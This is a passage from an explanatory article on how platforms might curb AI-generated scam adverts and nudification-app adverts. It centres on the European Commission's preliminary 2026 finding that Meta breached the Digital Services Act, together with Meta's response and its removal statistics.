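An advertiser also leaves more evidence than an anonymous user. The platform has a payment method, an account history and the web address the advert links to. It can ask for identification before accepting payment. These checks still work when a scammer generates a new version of the video to avoid hash matching.

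The drawback is that the platform earns money from the advert. Suppose an advertiser will spend $500 and the platform expects a scam to cost it $100 in complaints and lost trust. By the same formula, a platform that cared only about money would refuse the advert only if it were at least 83% likely to be a scam. If fines raised the expected cost to $4,500, the threshold would fall to 10%. Platforms could still refuse legitimate adverts, but this restricts speech much less than deleting someone's post, since the business can usually still publish its message without paying.

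### The Commission's preliminary case against Meta

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) cites millions of deceptive adverts that were shown billions of times in the EU. These totals cover all scam adverts, and the Commission doesn't say what share used AI.

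The case does involve AI, though. The Commission says Meta didn't sufficiently assess tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated or manipulated adverts in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. People who click on a scam advert typically land on a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details. The invented investment advert matches this description almost exactly.

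The Commission finds fault with both stages of Meta's work on the problem:

- **Risk assessment:** Meta didn't properly analyse how likely scam adverts were to spread or how severe the harm would be.
- **Mitigation:** Meta didn't put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts created to post scam adverts in large numbers, often automatically. Users who recognised scams also lacked adequate tools to report them.

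The Commission adds that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports, and that Meta seems not to have learned from experience. If so, this is a more serious criticism than any single missed advert, because companies are supposed to use the reports to notice when their measures aren't working.

To fix these problems, the Commission suggests verifying advertisers, letting users report many adverts easily, training reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks. None of these measures requires a better deepfake detector. Banks may be especially useful because they can see where victims' money goes.

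Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year, and that it already uses advertiser verification and AI tools against celebrity impersonation.

Both sides' figures can be true. If Meta removed 159 million scam adverts and missed five million, it would have caught 97% of them, but the five million could still have been shown billions of times. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company took down 92% of the 159 million before anyone reported them, which leaves nearly 13 million that it removed only after a report. The 92% doesn't show how many people saw those adverts before Meta removed them. If users find it hard to report scams, as the Commission claims, they will report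 fewer adverts before Meta removes them, and the percentage will look better than it should. A more useful figure would be the number of times scam adverts were shown before removal.

The Commission hasn't made a final decision. Meta can examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual revenue under the Act. That would be around $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, though any fine has to reflect the gravity and duration of the breach. Scam adverts have run for more than two and a half years since the Commission opened the investigation in April 2024.

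Platforms try to show adverts to people who are likely to respond, which for a scam can mean the people most likely to fall for it. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comments on whether to extend its rule against impersonation, or act in some other way, to cover this targeting when it helps impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America (2026).

### Adverts for the apps that make deepfakes

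Meta has also carried adverts for nudification apps, so the two harms are linked. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake may have learned about the app from an advert on Instagram. Blocking that advert could stop the image from being made, which neither hash matching nor a 48-hour removal rule can do.

Meta bans adverts for nudification apps, and in June 2025 it sued the company behind one network of these apps, according to Indicator reporting cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But a 2025 investigation by the journalist Craig Silverman, cited in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), found that a digital fashion start-up had run Meta adverts for another AI app with an "undress" option.

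Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 adverts for nudification apps, or about 3,700 a day. It also sent 46 companies legal demands to stop advertising the apps. Advertisers evidently still thought it worth trying to promote them months after the lawsuit. Meta doesn't say how many of the adverts ran before it removed them, how many people saw them or how much the advertisers paid.

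If a few dozen businesses bought most of the 344,000 adverts, Meta could block more adverts by identifying the buyers than by judging each advert separately. Some buyers would return through new accounts or describe their app as a fashion tool, so Meta would also have to test what an advertised app does with a photograph.
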